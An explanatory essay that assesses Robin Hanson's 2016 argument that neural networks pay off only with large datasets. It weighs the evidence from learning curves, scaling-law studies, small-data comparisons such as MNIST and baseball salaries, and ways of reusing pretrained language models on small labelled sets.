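# AI hype cycles and the claim that neural networks help only those with large datasets

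## The claim and its parts

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, usually to predict a quantity or sort things into categories. The idea is decades old, but as the psychologist Gary Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning* (2018), it attracted little notice until 2012, when a neural network took the lead in a well-known test of recognising objects in photographs. Networks soon also led in speech recognition and translation, and companies invested billions of dollars competing for the people who could build them. It was much less clear what networks offered an ordinary firm or clinic with a few hundred or a few thousand records of its own.

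In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a December 2016 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson compared neural networks to a new technology that helped only with the very largest pipes. Such a technology would produce vivid demonstrations and press coverage, but the total gain would probably be smaller than if it lowered the cost of pipes of every size. That broader gain could rival everything the world now spends on pipes, and most of it would come from small pipes if they account for most of the value of pipes. Hanson also repeated a computer scientist's remark, which had become Hanson's most widely shared tweet, that most firms asking for advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". He reported that people who had seen such projects from the inside agreed almost universally.

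### A shop predicting next week's sales

Suppose a shop wants to predict how many tubs of ice cream it will sell next week. It has two years of weekly records in a spreadsheet with 104 rows. Each row gives the temperature, whether the shop ran a promotion, and the number of tubs sold. These rows are the training data, the examples from which a model learns its settings. The number of tubs sold is the label, the right answer for each example.

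The shop should first find out how well it can forecast with almost no effort. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a 2023 textbook on demand forecasting by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, describes three such forecasts: the average of all past weeks, last week's figure, and the figure for the same week last year. Any of them can serve as a baseline, a simpler method to compare a new one against. For ice cream, the same week last year is the natural choice, because last week's figure lags behind the season and the overall average ignores it.

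Linear regression goes one step further. It gives each input a single weight, adds a constant, and sums the result:

sales = b + w₁ × temperature + w₂ × promotion

Suppose b = 200, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 80 fit the past weeks best. The forecast for a week at 20 degrees with a promotion is then 200 + 200 + 80 = 480 tubs. The shopkeeper can easily understand the model (each extra degree adds ten tubs to the forecast), and it needs only three numbers to be estimated from the 104 rows. But the model is rigid. If sales fall in extreme heat because people stay at home, a straight line will miss the drop unless somebody adds a column for very hot weeks.

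A neural network can find such a bend by itself. It consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed curve. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a unit receives the inputs 2, −1 and 3, with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The products add up to −2.0, which the curve turns into about 0.12, and the unit passes this result to the next layer. The curves allow the network to represent relationships that are not straight lines. "Deep" learning means that more than one layer of units stands between input and output. In training, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, compares them with the labels, and works backwards through the layers to find which weights to raise and which to lower to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

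This flexibility can be a problem when records are few. A modest network for the shop, with two inputs and two layers of 50 units, has 2,751 adjustable numbers, against three for the regression. It can therefore match all 104 past weeks almost exactly, including the week when roadworks kept customers away, and may then forecast poor sales whenever the temperature matches that week's. This is called overfitting, where a model fits chance details of its training examples and does worse on new cases. The risk rises with the complexity of the model, as TechTarget notes in its guide to overfitting. Engineers can reduce it by penalising large weights during training, so a count of adjustable numbers is not enough to tell which method will forecast better. To find out, the shop has to hold back some weeks, train both models on the rest, and compare their errors on the held-back weeks with the baseline's.

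### Five claims in one argument

Hanson's essay runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Neural networks need plentiful data to be worth using.
2. Most of the economic value of prediction lies in small problems.
3. The prediction method is rarely what holds an organisation back.
4. Fashion pushes organisations into using the new methods where they do not fit.
5. The boom must therefore bust.

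Every part of the claim except the bust is a claim about facts, but Hanson offered no measurements for any of it. He relied on the remark about linear regression, what he had heard from practitioners, and an economist's expectations about how organisations behave.

The Overcoming Bias essay's claim about the need for data becomes stronger as the essay goes on. Early on, it says that the new methods "shine more when data is plentiful" and need more skilled staff, so they are most promising for the largest problems. By the end, it compares them to a technology "only useful on very large pipes". Few people would dispute the milder claim, but the essay's conclusion depends on something close to the stronger one. To test the stronger claim, one can train a network and a simpler method on the same task with more and more examples, and see at what point, if any, the network performs better.

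The claim that most value lies in small problems is harder to check. Hanson measured value by the income of people and firms who specialise in prediction, which he took to be a small fraction of the world economy. He wrote that simple methods on small, simple datasets achieve most of that value. Even if this was right in 2016, it describes the uses that existing methods had already made possible. A shop could put temperatures and sales into a regression but could not do the same with customers' letters or photographs of its shelves, so problems of that sort had hardly any share of the value. The pipe comparison likewise measures an invention mainly against the pipes already in the ground. Hanson allowed in passing that a general improvement might be worth much more than current spending, but he did not consider that a technology might be poor at the old small problems and good at new ones.

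The claim that the method is seldom the bottleneck has the most practical detail behind it. Better predictions may add little to the decision at hand. The data may be in the wrong form, or belong to a department that does not want to share it, and acting on a forecast may require a reorganisation. Hanson had heard that careful thought about what to predict from which data, followed by careful cleaning and merging, matters more than the technique. For example, in weeks when the shop sold out of ice cream, its records show sales rather than demand, and a neural network trained on those records will learn the error just as a regression does.

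Some evidence from business forecasting supports the same view. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 study by Morlidge, which found that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than repeating the last figure. Much forecasting effort apparently adds nothing. The finding is not specific to neural networks, though, and according to the same chapter, simple methods fall short when strong forces such as promotions drive demand or when extra accuracy is worth a lot of money.

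Hanson argued that when new methods become fashionable, managers who do not understand them press their subordinates to find uses for them. The subordinates comply, or appear to, partly to look skilled. In ordinary times, he argued, organisations adopt some techniques too early and others too late, and there is no strong reason to expect the mistakes to lean heavily in one direction. A fashion tilts them towards overuse. Whether firms did misapply neural networks is a factual question. Hanson expected the misuse to cause a net loss on small problems, but he declined to say whether that loss outweighed the gains from the few large successes.

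### From limited value to a bust

The last step is a conditional inference about the hope (or fear) of very large changes, which Hanson illustrated with Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. He reasoned that if neural networks were about to cause a change of that size, they would create value equal to a substantial part of the world economy, and the prediction industry would soon take in a similar share of the world's income. The early stages should already be visible in striking rates of success, new revenue in many fields and much higher share prices. Hanson saw none of this, and heard that in the areas where most of the value lay, most attempts to use the new methods did worse than the old methods. He concluded that the boom would have to bust soon to the extent that it rested on such hopes.

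He allowed for exceptions, possibly large ones. Self-driving cars seemed a plausible one, since they had plenty of the right data and a potential reward large enough to justify the most advanced methods. But even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, the rate of job automation would still be within its historical range. Another ten occupations of that size would have to be automated in the same period for the rate to be clearly outside that range, and even that would not amount to half of all jobs in two decades.

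The evidence on jobs so far mostly supports Hanson. In *Automation*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he described a study with Keller Scholl that used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They found no significant change in the average level of automation or in the features that best predicted it. The strongest predictor was an old-fashioned one, whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. They conceded that if the experts' standards had drifted, automation could have risen greatly without showing up in the reports. A follow-up post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, has a note from May 2025 that five more years of data change the results little. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) used different data, covering 2019 to 2024, and found that the occupations where AI was most applicable grew overall in both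 employment and wages. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk did have weaker employment than low-risk ones, so the old ranking had some predictive value, but exposure to the technology did not lead directly to lost jobs.

The essay's prediction that a bust would come "soon" is harder to defend. In a September 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still saw nothing to set the boom apart from earlier ones, when people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. Seven years later, the economist Paul Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) described a huge boom in spending on data centres. Shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak by early November 2026, and Krugman would not say whether this was the turning point. Even if it was, a bust ten years after the essay is hard to count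 as "soon". It was also a different boom by then, since much of the later investment went into general-purpose language models, whereas the essay dealt with methods for predicting particular things from a firm's own data.

Hanson's inference links the prediction industry's income to the value it creates, but Krugman also writes that AI may bring large economic benefits while the companies paying for it fail to capture enough of them to cover their costs. If so, the industry's income is a poor measure of that value, and investors could lose a great deal of money on a technology that is useful to almost everyone. Neither a bust nor a long boom would show how much value the technology creates.

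### The reception in 2016 and 2017

In one online discussion of the essay, a reader who had spent a summer on neural networks reported that nearly all of the time went into getting good training data, and that with such data the group's previous method would have worked just as well, and faster. This is one person's experience, from a project undertaken mainly to learn, but it fits what Hanson had been hearing. Another reader asked whether the boom would bust at all, or whether more general designs that needed less supervision and less data would replace existing methods. Hanson did not allow for that possibility and treated the need for data as a fixed property of the technology. Later, the practice of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general body of data before anyone applies it to a particular task, put that assumption in doubt.

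When the technology site TechSpot republished Hanson's essay as *This AI boom will also bust*, several readers objected to the title. One wrote that AI is more than a fancy way to predict things, and that a headline about an "AI boom" was too broad for an article about business data. Others replied that the money was in business prediction. The objection has grown stronger since. Under the original post, a commenter had dismissed a list of possible uses for deep learning, including help desks and composing music, as a long way from acceptable. Broady and colleagues note that by August 2025 a commercial service was producing studio-grade music from a written description.

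A few weeks before Hanson's essay, Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning to programmers, published a contrary view in *It used to be called big data and now it's called deep learning* (2016). Thomas was responding to an investor's quip that "big data" had become "machine learning" and then "deep learning". In an argument close to Hanson's complaint about fashion, Thomas called big data an empty marketing term that had led companies to believe size was what mattered and to buy expensive hardware they did not need. But Thomas thought deep learning was different and would have an impact on the scale of the internet's, and that people often overrated the importance of large datasets. Thomas cited three systems as evidence: an image classifier trained on 2,000 examples, a lung cancer detector trained on 1,000 scans that was more accurate than a panel of four radiologists,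 and a face detector trained on four pictures containing 18 faces.

These cases count against any claim that neural networks are useless without big data. They count less against Hanson's claim about typical firms, because all three involve images, where linear regression was never a serious rival, and none resembles the shop's spreadsheet. Thomas also chose them as examples of success and did not indicate how often similar attempts fail.

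### Marcus on data hunger

In January 2018, Marcus made the sceptical case more fully in an academic paper listing ten concerns about deep learning. The first was that it is "data hungry". A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say who has one. Marcus argued that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a definition like that, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained on roughly a million labelled pictures. Marcus concluded that deep learning is often not the ideal solution where data are limited.

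Marcus added that new cases must also resemble the training examples, a condition missing from Hanson's essay. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, and the training set contained only even ones, which end in 0. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14, for example, when given 15. More even numbers would not obviously have helped, because no example required the last digit to be a 1. An organisation with a very large dataset can have the same trouble if the cases it now faces differ from the ones it recorded.

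Marcus's worry about hype was also more guarded than Hanson's prediction. He pointed to the claim by Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, that machines could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus thought that if chatbots and driverless cars fell short of promises like that, the field could face another AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest like the one in the 1970s, but he did not call this inevitable. He described deep learning as one tool among many and did not want anyone to abandon it. He was mainly concerned with how to reach general AI, while Hanson was concerned with what firms could earn from their data, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

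Marcus considered a way around the shortage of labelled examples. Some leading researchers hoped to train networks on unlabelled material, for instance by having them predict the next frame of a film, so that the actual next frame serves as the label. He thought the approach useful but expected systems built that way to still need a lot of data. He was right in that today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text. But a firm that uses such a model does not have to supply that text, and Hanson's argument depends on how much data the user must have.

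For models trained from scratch on one task, the dispute of 2016 to 2018 was narrower than it seemed. Two of Thomas's three examples used at least a thousand images, which is within the range where Marcus said deep learning works best. Neither of them compared how the errors of a network and a simpler method change on a single task as the number of training examples grows.

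## How accuracy depends on the amount of training data

Methods can be compared by their learning curves, which plot a model's error on new cases against the number of examples it learned from. Two methods can have curves of quite different shapes on the same task.

In the shop's regression, all 104 weeks help to set each of the three numbers, so one odd week shifts the line only slightly. A network can bend near that week and leave its other predictions almost unchanged, so the effect of the roadworks gets into its forecast. If the shop had twenty weeks at about that temperature instead of one, their one-off effects would mostly cancel out, and the network would bend only where sales really do. A flexible model needs more examples because it has to learn the shape of the relationship as well as its size. The regression settles with much less data. After that, much of its remaining error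 may come from bends that a straight line cannot follow, and more weeks will not reduce that error.

### The learning curve as a formula

For many methods the curve roughly fits a short formula, where n is the number of training examples:

error(n) = a × n^(−b) + c

The last term, c, is the floor, the error that remains however many examples there are. Some of it comes from chance, since tub sales differ even between two weeks with the same weather and promotion. Some may also come from wrong labels or from a model too rigid for the task. The other term is the reducible error, where a sets its starting size and b sets how fast it shrinks as examples are added.

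Suppose a model trained on 1,000 examples is wrong 25 percent of the time, the floor is 5 percent, and b is 0.25. The reducible error is 20 points. Multiplying the data by 16 halves it, because 16 to the power 0.25 is 2, so 16,000 examples bring the total error down to 15 percent. Halving the reducible error again, which brings the total to 10 percent, takes 256,000 examples. In general, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is only four times as much if b is 0.5.

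To see where a network overtakes a simpler method, one needs both curves. Take two invented ones, in percent:

simple model: error = 50 × n^(−0.5) + 20

network: error = 400 × n^(−0.5) + 10

With 100 examples, the simple model is wrong 25 percent of the time and the network 50 percent. Their error rates are equal at 1,225 examples, and at 10,000 the network is wrong 14 percent of the time and the simple model 20.5 percent. The crossing point depends heavily on the gap between the floors. If the true relationship were a straight line, the floors would be equal and this network would never match the simple model. If the simple model's floor were very high, as linear regression's is on photographs, the network could become more accurate with very few examples. The number of examples that makes a network worthwhile therefore varies by task, and Hanson's stronger claim would hold only if the crossing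 point were at a very large number of examples on nearly every task.

An organisation can plot its own accuracy curves by training each method on a tenth, a fifth and then half of its records, and extend the curves to predict accuracy on larger datasets. Researchers have tried to make such predictions since at least 1993, according to the literature review in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023).

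### Measurements in 2017

Until 2017, most image researchers trained their networks on about a million labelled pictures, as they had in 2012, although computers had become far more powerful. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used 300 million images from a Google collection. An algorithm had labelled them using web pages and user behaviour, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. In an early large test of pretraining, the researchers trained a network on these images and then trained it further on standard tasks.

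Performance on those tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase produced about the same gain. On the standard test of recognising objects, the network reached 79.2 percent accuracy, against 77.5 percent for the same design trained only on that test's own 1.2 million pictures. That gain of 1.7 points took 250 times as many images. Larger networks benefited more from the extra data. On a test of locating objects in pictures, a network with 152 layers gained 3 percent and one with 50 layers gained 1.87 percent. Sun and colleagues suspected that an earlier study had seen the benefit level off at 100 million images partly because it used small networks.

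A few months later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured learning curves directly in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They divided large datasets into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best network for each size. On every task, they found a range of dataset sizes over which error fell as a power of the number of examples, as in the formula above. Theory had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were much smaller. The last column of the table below is calculated from these exponents.

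| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in pictures | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Turning speech into text | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

These exponents come from curves fitted without a floor, because none of the real tasks had reached one. But nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so there must be a floor for language, and halving the total error may be impossible with any amount of text. The language exponents therefore understate how quickly more data reduces the error above the floor, and the curves overstate how far the total error can fall. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. When Hestness and colleagues counted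 a picture as correctly classified if the right answer was among the network's five best guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488.

Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two very different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. An improvement in method therefore reduces error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor would, and that factor is larger where the curve is flatter. A design that cuts error by 10 percent is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the data when b is 0.3, but about five times when b is 0.066. The need for data is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks, even when they learn from scratch.

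### The small-data region

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that with the smallest datasets, adding examples made almost no difference. They called this range the small data region. In their image task, which had 1,000 categories, networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per category, or 25,000 in all, were wrong about 99.9 percent of the time, the same as random guessing. The formula does not hold in this region, so a pilot study with that little data will make a network look useless, however well it might do with ten times as much.

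The boundary depends partly on how people train the network. The team had removed weight regularisation, the standard protection against overfitting, to study the effect of model size. They also found that poorly configured networks could remain at chance accuracy even with enough data for a well-configured one to learn. A result no better than chance may therefore be due to too few examples or a poorly configured network.

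The smooth decline also has exceptions. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (2020) describes "double descent", in which extra data, a larger model or longer training can temporarily make a network less accurate. This happens when the network is only just able to fit all its training examples, because in effect only one setting of its weights will fit them, and that setting is very sensitive to wrong labels. Someone who sees accuracy fall after adding records may have reached this point, so measuring accuracy at more than two dataset sizes is worthwhile before drawing a curve.

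### Language models and their appetite for text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised that developers who increased their computing power tenfold should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the model's size.

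Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and fitted a learning curve with two reducible terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains because part of any text is unpredictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can reduce one of these added errors only by increasing the other. The best balance was to increase N and D in roughly equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computing power.

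The disagreement came largely from how training was scheduled. Developers usually make each adjustment to a model smaller as training goes on, following a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used a single schedule length and took their results for smaller amounts of data partway through long runs, before the adjustments had become small. Those results were worse than a run planned for that amount of data would have given, which distorted the estimated value of data.

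Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. On one covering many academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

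For word prediction, the fit also implies an exponent for data of a little under 0.3, against Baidu's 0.066, probably in large part because it separates out the floor. On that estimate, halving the part of the error due to limited data takes eleven or twelve times as much text, rather than the 36,000 times in the table above. That is still a lot of text when the starting point is hundreds of billions of tokens.

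Chinchilla's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this rule only minimises training error for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and train it on far more text to make up for its size. Some developers now use 2,000 tokens per parameter.

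### When data is the limit

Those measurements assumed that fresh text would never run out, which developers now have reason to doubt. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. They asked how best to train a model if data were fixed and computing power were unlimited, using only 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words.

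Training repeatedly on the same text and making the model bigger both helped at first and then did harm. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero during training unless the examples keep pushing it away. Developers commonly set its strength at 0.1, a value inherited from earlier models, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With that correction, larger models were consistently better, even at 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text.

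Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The average of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, so the average draws on more of them. Large groups worked best when the models individually overfitted somewhat, since averaging removes much of the resulting error.

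Together, these changes made training on 200 million tokens as effective as the ordinary recipe would be with 5.17 times as many. That figure compares projected limits as the size and number of models approach infinity, so the exact gain won't occur in practice. But much of it is possible at a modest scale. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's advantage. In a separate test, the team further trained existing models on mathematical text, and a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion.

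This makes an important change to the picture from 2017 and 2022, because it shows that a developer can use more computing power to make up for much of a shortage of data. It helps an ordinary firm much less, because even 200 million tokens is the text of well over a thousand novels, and the firm would also have to pay for the computing.

### Eighty handwritten digits

A dispute over a much smaller dataset also involved poor regularisation and poor training. In May 2017 the biostatistician Jeff Leek advised in a post on the blog Simply Statistics, "Don't use deep learning your data isn't that big". Many biologists have only dozens or hundreds of cases, and Leek argued that simple models with few parameters do better on datasets of that size.

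Leek's demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The task was to tell zeros from ones with about 80 training examples. Leek's simple method picked the ten most informative features and fitted a linear model to those alone. This could work because a one usually has ink in the middle, where a zero has a hole. Cordero (2017) reports in *When not to use deep learning* that the linear model did better than a simple deep network. Leek reported that its lead was slight and that the network caught up with more examples.

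In Simply Statistics' *Prediction* (2014), Leek described the ten-feature method, which tests each variable separately against the outcome, always keeps the ten with the strongest statistical evidence, and fits a linear model to them. It appeared to beat the lasso, a more sophisticated kind of regression, in every set-up tried. Then a reader found a mistake in the code, which had scored the method on its own training examples. Simply Statistics (2014) reported that the two methods were about equal after the correction.

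Andrew Beam, a researcher in machine learning for medicine, answered the 2017 post with *You can probably use deep learning even if your data isn't that big* and published the code as *deep_learning_works*. Beam reran the comparison with a properly trained network, which beat the ten-feature model even with very few examples. According to *Using ANNs on small data* (2017), another account from that summer, Beam's main point was that networks can work on small datasets if one uses the available regularisation methods.

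Leek's result shows that a network set up without much care can lose to ten well-chosen features, which matters because many people who try a network will set it up that way. It does not show that 80 examples are too few, since Beam's network won on the same kind of task. Beam's result refutes a general rule against using networks on small datasets, but the task was favourable because zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, the labels are nearly all correct, and the data are pictures. Predicting which patients will relapse has none of these advantages.

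The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about effort. Cordero thought it was a myth that deep learning cannot work on small samples, but still advised trying other methods first, because somebody has to choose the layers, regularisation and training schedule, and for many everyday problems the gain is too small to justify the time. Hanson also argued that the new methods need more skilled staff, and Beam's reply weakens that argument less than it weakens the one about data.

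### Baseball salaries

The lecture slides *When to Use Deep Learning* compare three models on noisier data, using a textbook example that predicts the 1987 salaries of 263 baseball players from 19 statistics on each. The models learned from 176 of the players and then predicted the salaries of the other 87. They were an ordinary linear regression, the lasso (which penalises large weights so that many of them become exactly zero), and a neural network with a single layer of 64 units.

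| Model | Average error (thousands of dollars) | Share of variation explained | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 257.4 | 0.54 | 1,345 |
| Linear regression | 254.7 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Lasso | 252.3 | 0.51 | 12 |

The differences between the models are too small to rank them on 87 players. The lasso has the lowest average error but also explains the least variation. The linear models are more convenient. They take moments to fit and anyone can see from them what an extra home run is worth, while *When to Use Deep Learning* describes finding good settings for the network as "nontrivial". The slides recommend choosing the simplest method when several perform about equally well.

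Lack of data only partly explains the tie. The same slides report that simple linear models also matched neural networks on stock-market data and film reviews. According to them, deep learning's great successes have tended to come with large datasets where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in image recognition. A player's salary depends on negotiations, injuries and the club's finances, none of which appear in the 19 statistics. Without that information, all three models may already be near the lowest error possible with these statistics.

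The network also did better than its size would suggest. It had more than seven parameters for every player it learned from, and by a simple count it should have overfitted badly. In 2018, Richard Berk and colleagues found similar resistance to overfitting on 116 mostly small real datasets, using networks with hundreds of parameters per training example. They showed that such a network can be split into many smaller ones whose errors are only weakly related, so the whole behaves much like an average of separate models. Baldi (2024) rejects the old rule that a model should have no more parameters than examples, and argues that choosing a model's complexity by the amount of data makes no sense from a Bayesian point of view. Collecting less data does not make the world simpler. Still, a larger model need not predict better, as the baseball results show.

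### What can stand in for data

Even without a pretrained model, people can reduce what a network has to learn from examples, for example by building knowledge of the problem into its design. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. It therefore has far fewer weights to learn, and what it learns about a curved stroke in one corner also applies in the others.

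*Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020) tested how much convolution helps on an artificial task. The task has 4,000 training examples, each a row of 40 numbers containing a distorted, shifted version of one of ten shapes. A linear model classified 32 percent of new examples correctly, a plain network 68 percent and a convolutional network 94 percent. When the researchers shuffled the 40 positions in the same way for every example, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 56 percent, below the plain network's original score. Shuffling keeps all the information but separates the neighbouring numbers that convolution relies on. The columns of a spreadsheet have no natural order, so convolution would not help with that kind of data.

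Altered copies of the examples can also substitute for more data. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if it moves one pixel to the left, so one labelled picture can yield several. Again, somebody has to know which changes don't affect the answer. The shop cannot add five degrees to a week's temperature and assume that it would have sold the same number of tubs.

Regularisation adds a more general assumption, that simpler explanations are more likely to hold for new cases. Besides weight decay, a common form is dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The strength of regularisation needs tuning, and *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* points out that the repeated training runs can become expensive. Tuning is also less reliable with few records, because few are left over to judge it by.

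The writer and scientist Michael Nielsen tried these measures on tiny subsets of the handwritten digits and tested the results on 10,000 other pictures. This time the pictures covered all ten digits, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 picture per digit | 5 per digit | 10 per digit | All 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 41.85 | 69.43 | 75.09 | 94.81 |
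| Plain network | 42.00 | 69.47 | 75.33 | 97.01 |
| Convolutional network with dropout | 56.91 | 76.65 | 86.53 | 99.11 |
| The same, with shifted copies | 55.25 | 84.38 | 92.07 | 99.34 |

The top two rows give the comparison missing from the argument between Thomas and Marcus. The plain network did as well as the linear classifier with ten pictures in all and pulled ahead only with many more, so its flexibility neither helped nor hurt on the small sets. Nielsen warned that these were rough baselines with little tuning, so small differences are not meaningful, but the improvement from convolution is too large to dismiss. With ten pictures per digit, convolution, dropout and shifted copies together cut the error from about 25 percent to 8 percent by building in assumptions about pictures, without collecting any more of them.

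Practitioners' rules of thumb look very cautious beside these results. In *Put down the deep learning*, a talk to programmers, Tatman (2019) suggested using deep learning with more than 5,000 labelled items per category. The full set of digits has almost exactly that many per digit. Going from 10 pictures per digit to 5,000 reduced the error of Nielsen's best network from 7.9 percent to 0.7, which could decide whether a bank can trust it to read cheques. But with only 10 pictures per digit, the network was already far better than the linear classifier. Tatman's rule is more sensible as advice about the practical demands of deep learning, since the same talk listed time, money and a tolerance for "weird errors" among the conditions for using it.

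Nielsen also used a network already trained on 1.28 million photographs to extract features from the digits. With ten pictures per digit and shifted copies, this reached 84.66 percent accuracy, better than the simple baselines but well below the 92.07 percent of the small network trained from scratch. Photographs of animals and objects are not much like pen strokes, and Nielsen thought other ways of reusing the network might do better.

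## Using models trained on other people's data

Reusing a pretrained network has worked far better elsewhere than it did on Nielsen's handwritten digits. To predict the next word well, a language model has to learn during pretraining that "refund" and "money back" occur in similar places, and that a fever can follow an operation. Someone who builds on the model only needs examples that show which of the distinctions it already makes matter for their task. The model's maker still needs a very large dataset.

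Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients' messages into five classes: appointments, prescriptions, test results, bills and urgent symptoms. A member of staff has labelled 100 old messages, 20 from each class. A word-counting classifier trained only on these messages learns nothing about words that don't appear in them. If none of them mentions stitches, the classifier has almost no basis for sorting the message "my stitches are weeping". A large language model has been trained on text that mentions stitches and weeping wounds many times. The clinic can use such a model in three ways, which differ mainly in what the clinic's labels change.

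### A simple classifier on the model's features

Each layer of a language model turns a message into a list of numbers. The list from the last layer before the output is a compact description of the message, and its entries are called features. The clinic can store the features of each of its 100 labelled messages as a row in a table and fit a small, ordinary classifier to the table. This training sets only the classifier's weights and leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

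Buckmann and Hill, two researchers at the Bank of England, tested this on 17 tasks, such as spotting spam or irony, in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024). They used a free seven-billion-parameter model that they could run on their own machines, so they did not have to send private text elsewhere. The model turned each text into 4,096 features. They fitted a logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that gives probabilities, to these features, with a penalty on large weights. Average accuracy was 69 percent with 10 labelled examples, 75 percent with 30, 80 percent with 100 and 83 percent with 400. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, which received instructions but no examples, averaged 77 percent. When the researchers asked the small model directly for an answer, it did much worse than GPT-4 on most tasks, so its features contained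 useful information that its answers did not reflect.

For five classes, the clinic's classifier would have 5 × 4,097 = 20,485 weights, about 200 for every labelled message. Buckmann and Hill's tasks had at most four classes but a similar imbalance between weights and examples, and the penalty on large weights was enough to make the method work. The features also improved substantially when they wrapped each text in a question, such as whether a tweet was ironic. The clinic could add a line to each message asking which of the five classes it belongs to.

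Training on equal numbers of messages per class can bias the clinic's classifier toward rare classes. If 20 of 100 training messages are urgent, the classifier's probabilities will reflect a rate of one in five, when the true rate may be one in fifty. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a spam filter trained on balanced data scored 88.0 percent on mail that was 5 percent spam, while a prompted model given no labels scored 97.4 percent. The clinic can correct for this by estimating the real shares from a week's messages and adjusting the classifier's probabilities to match.

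### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model itself. The clinic adds an output layer with five units, one for each class, and trains the whole model on its labelled messages. This is ordinary training from a much better starting point. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

The adjustments have to be small because large ones overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Results can also vary a lot between training runs when examples are few. This is a known problem, and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) had to allow for it in its experiments. The clinic would do well to repeat the training several times before trusting a result.

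According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), fine-tuning typically starts to help at 50 to 100 examples. Adding more examples often helps well beyond that point. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a model fine-tuned to identify customers' needs improved steadily from 75 to 600 examples and then levelled off. It did about as well with 600 examples from four product categories as with 600 from ten. The clinic's 100 messages are near the bottom of the useful range.

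### In-context learning

With in-context learning, the user puts the examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. The clinic describes the five classes, adds a few labelled messages and ends with the new message, and the model continues with the name of a class. The model's weights don't change, so the clinic has to include the same examples with every new message. Users typically include between zero and a few dozen examples.

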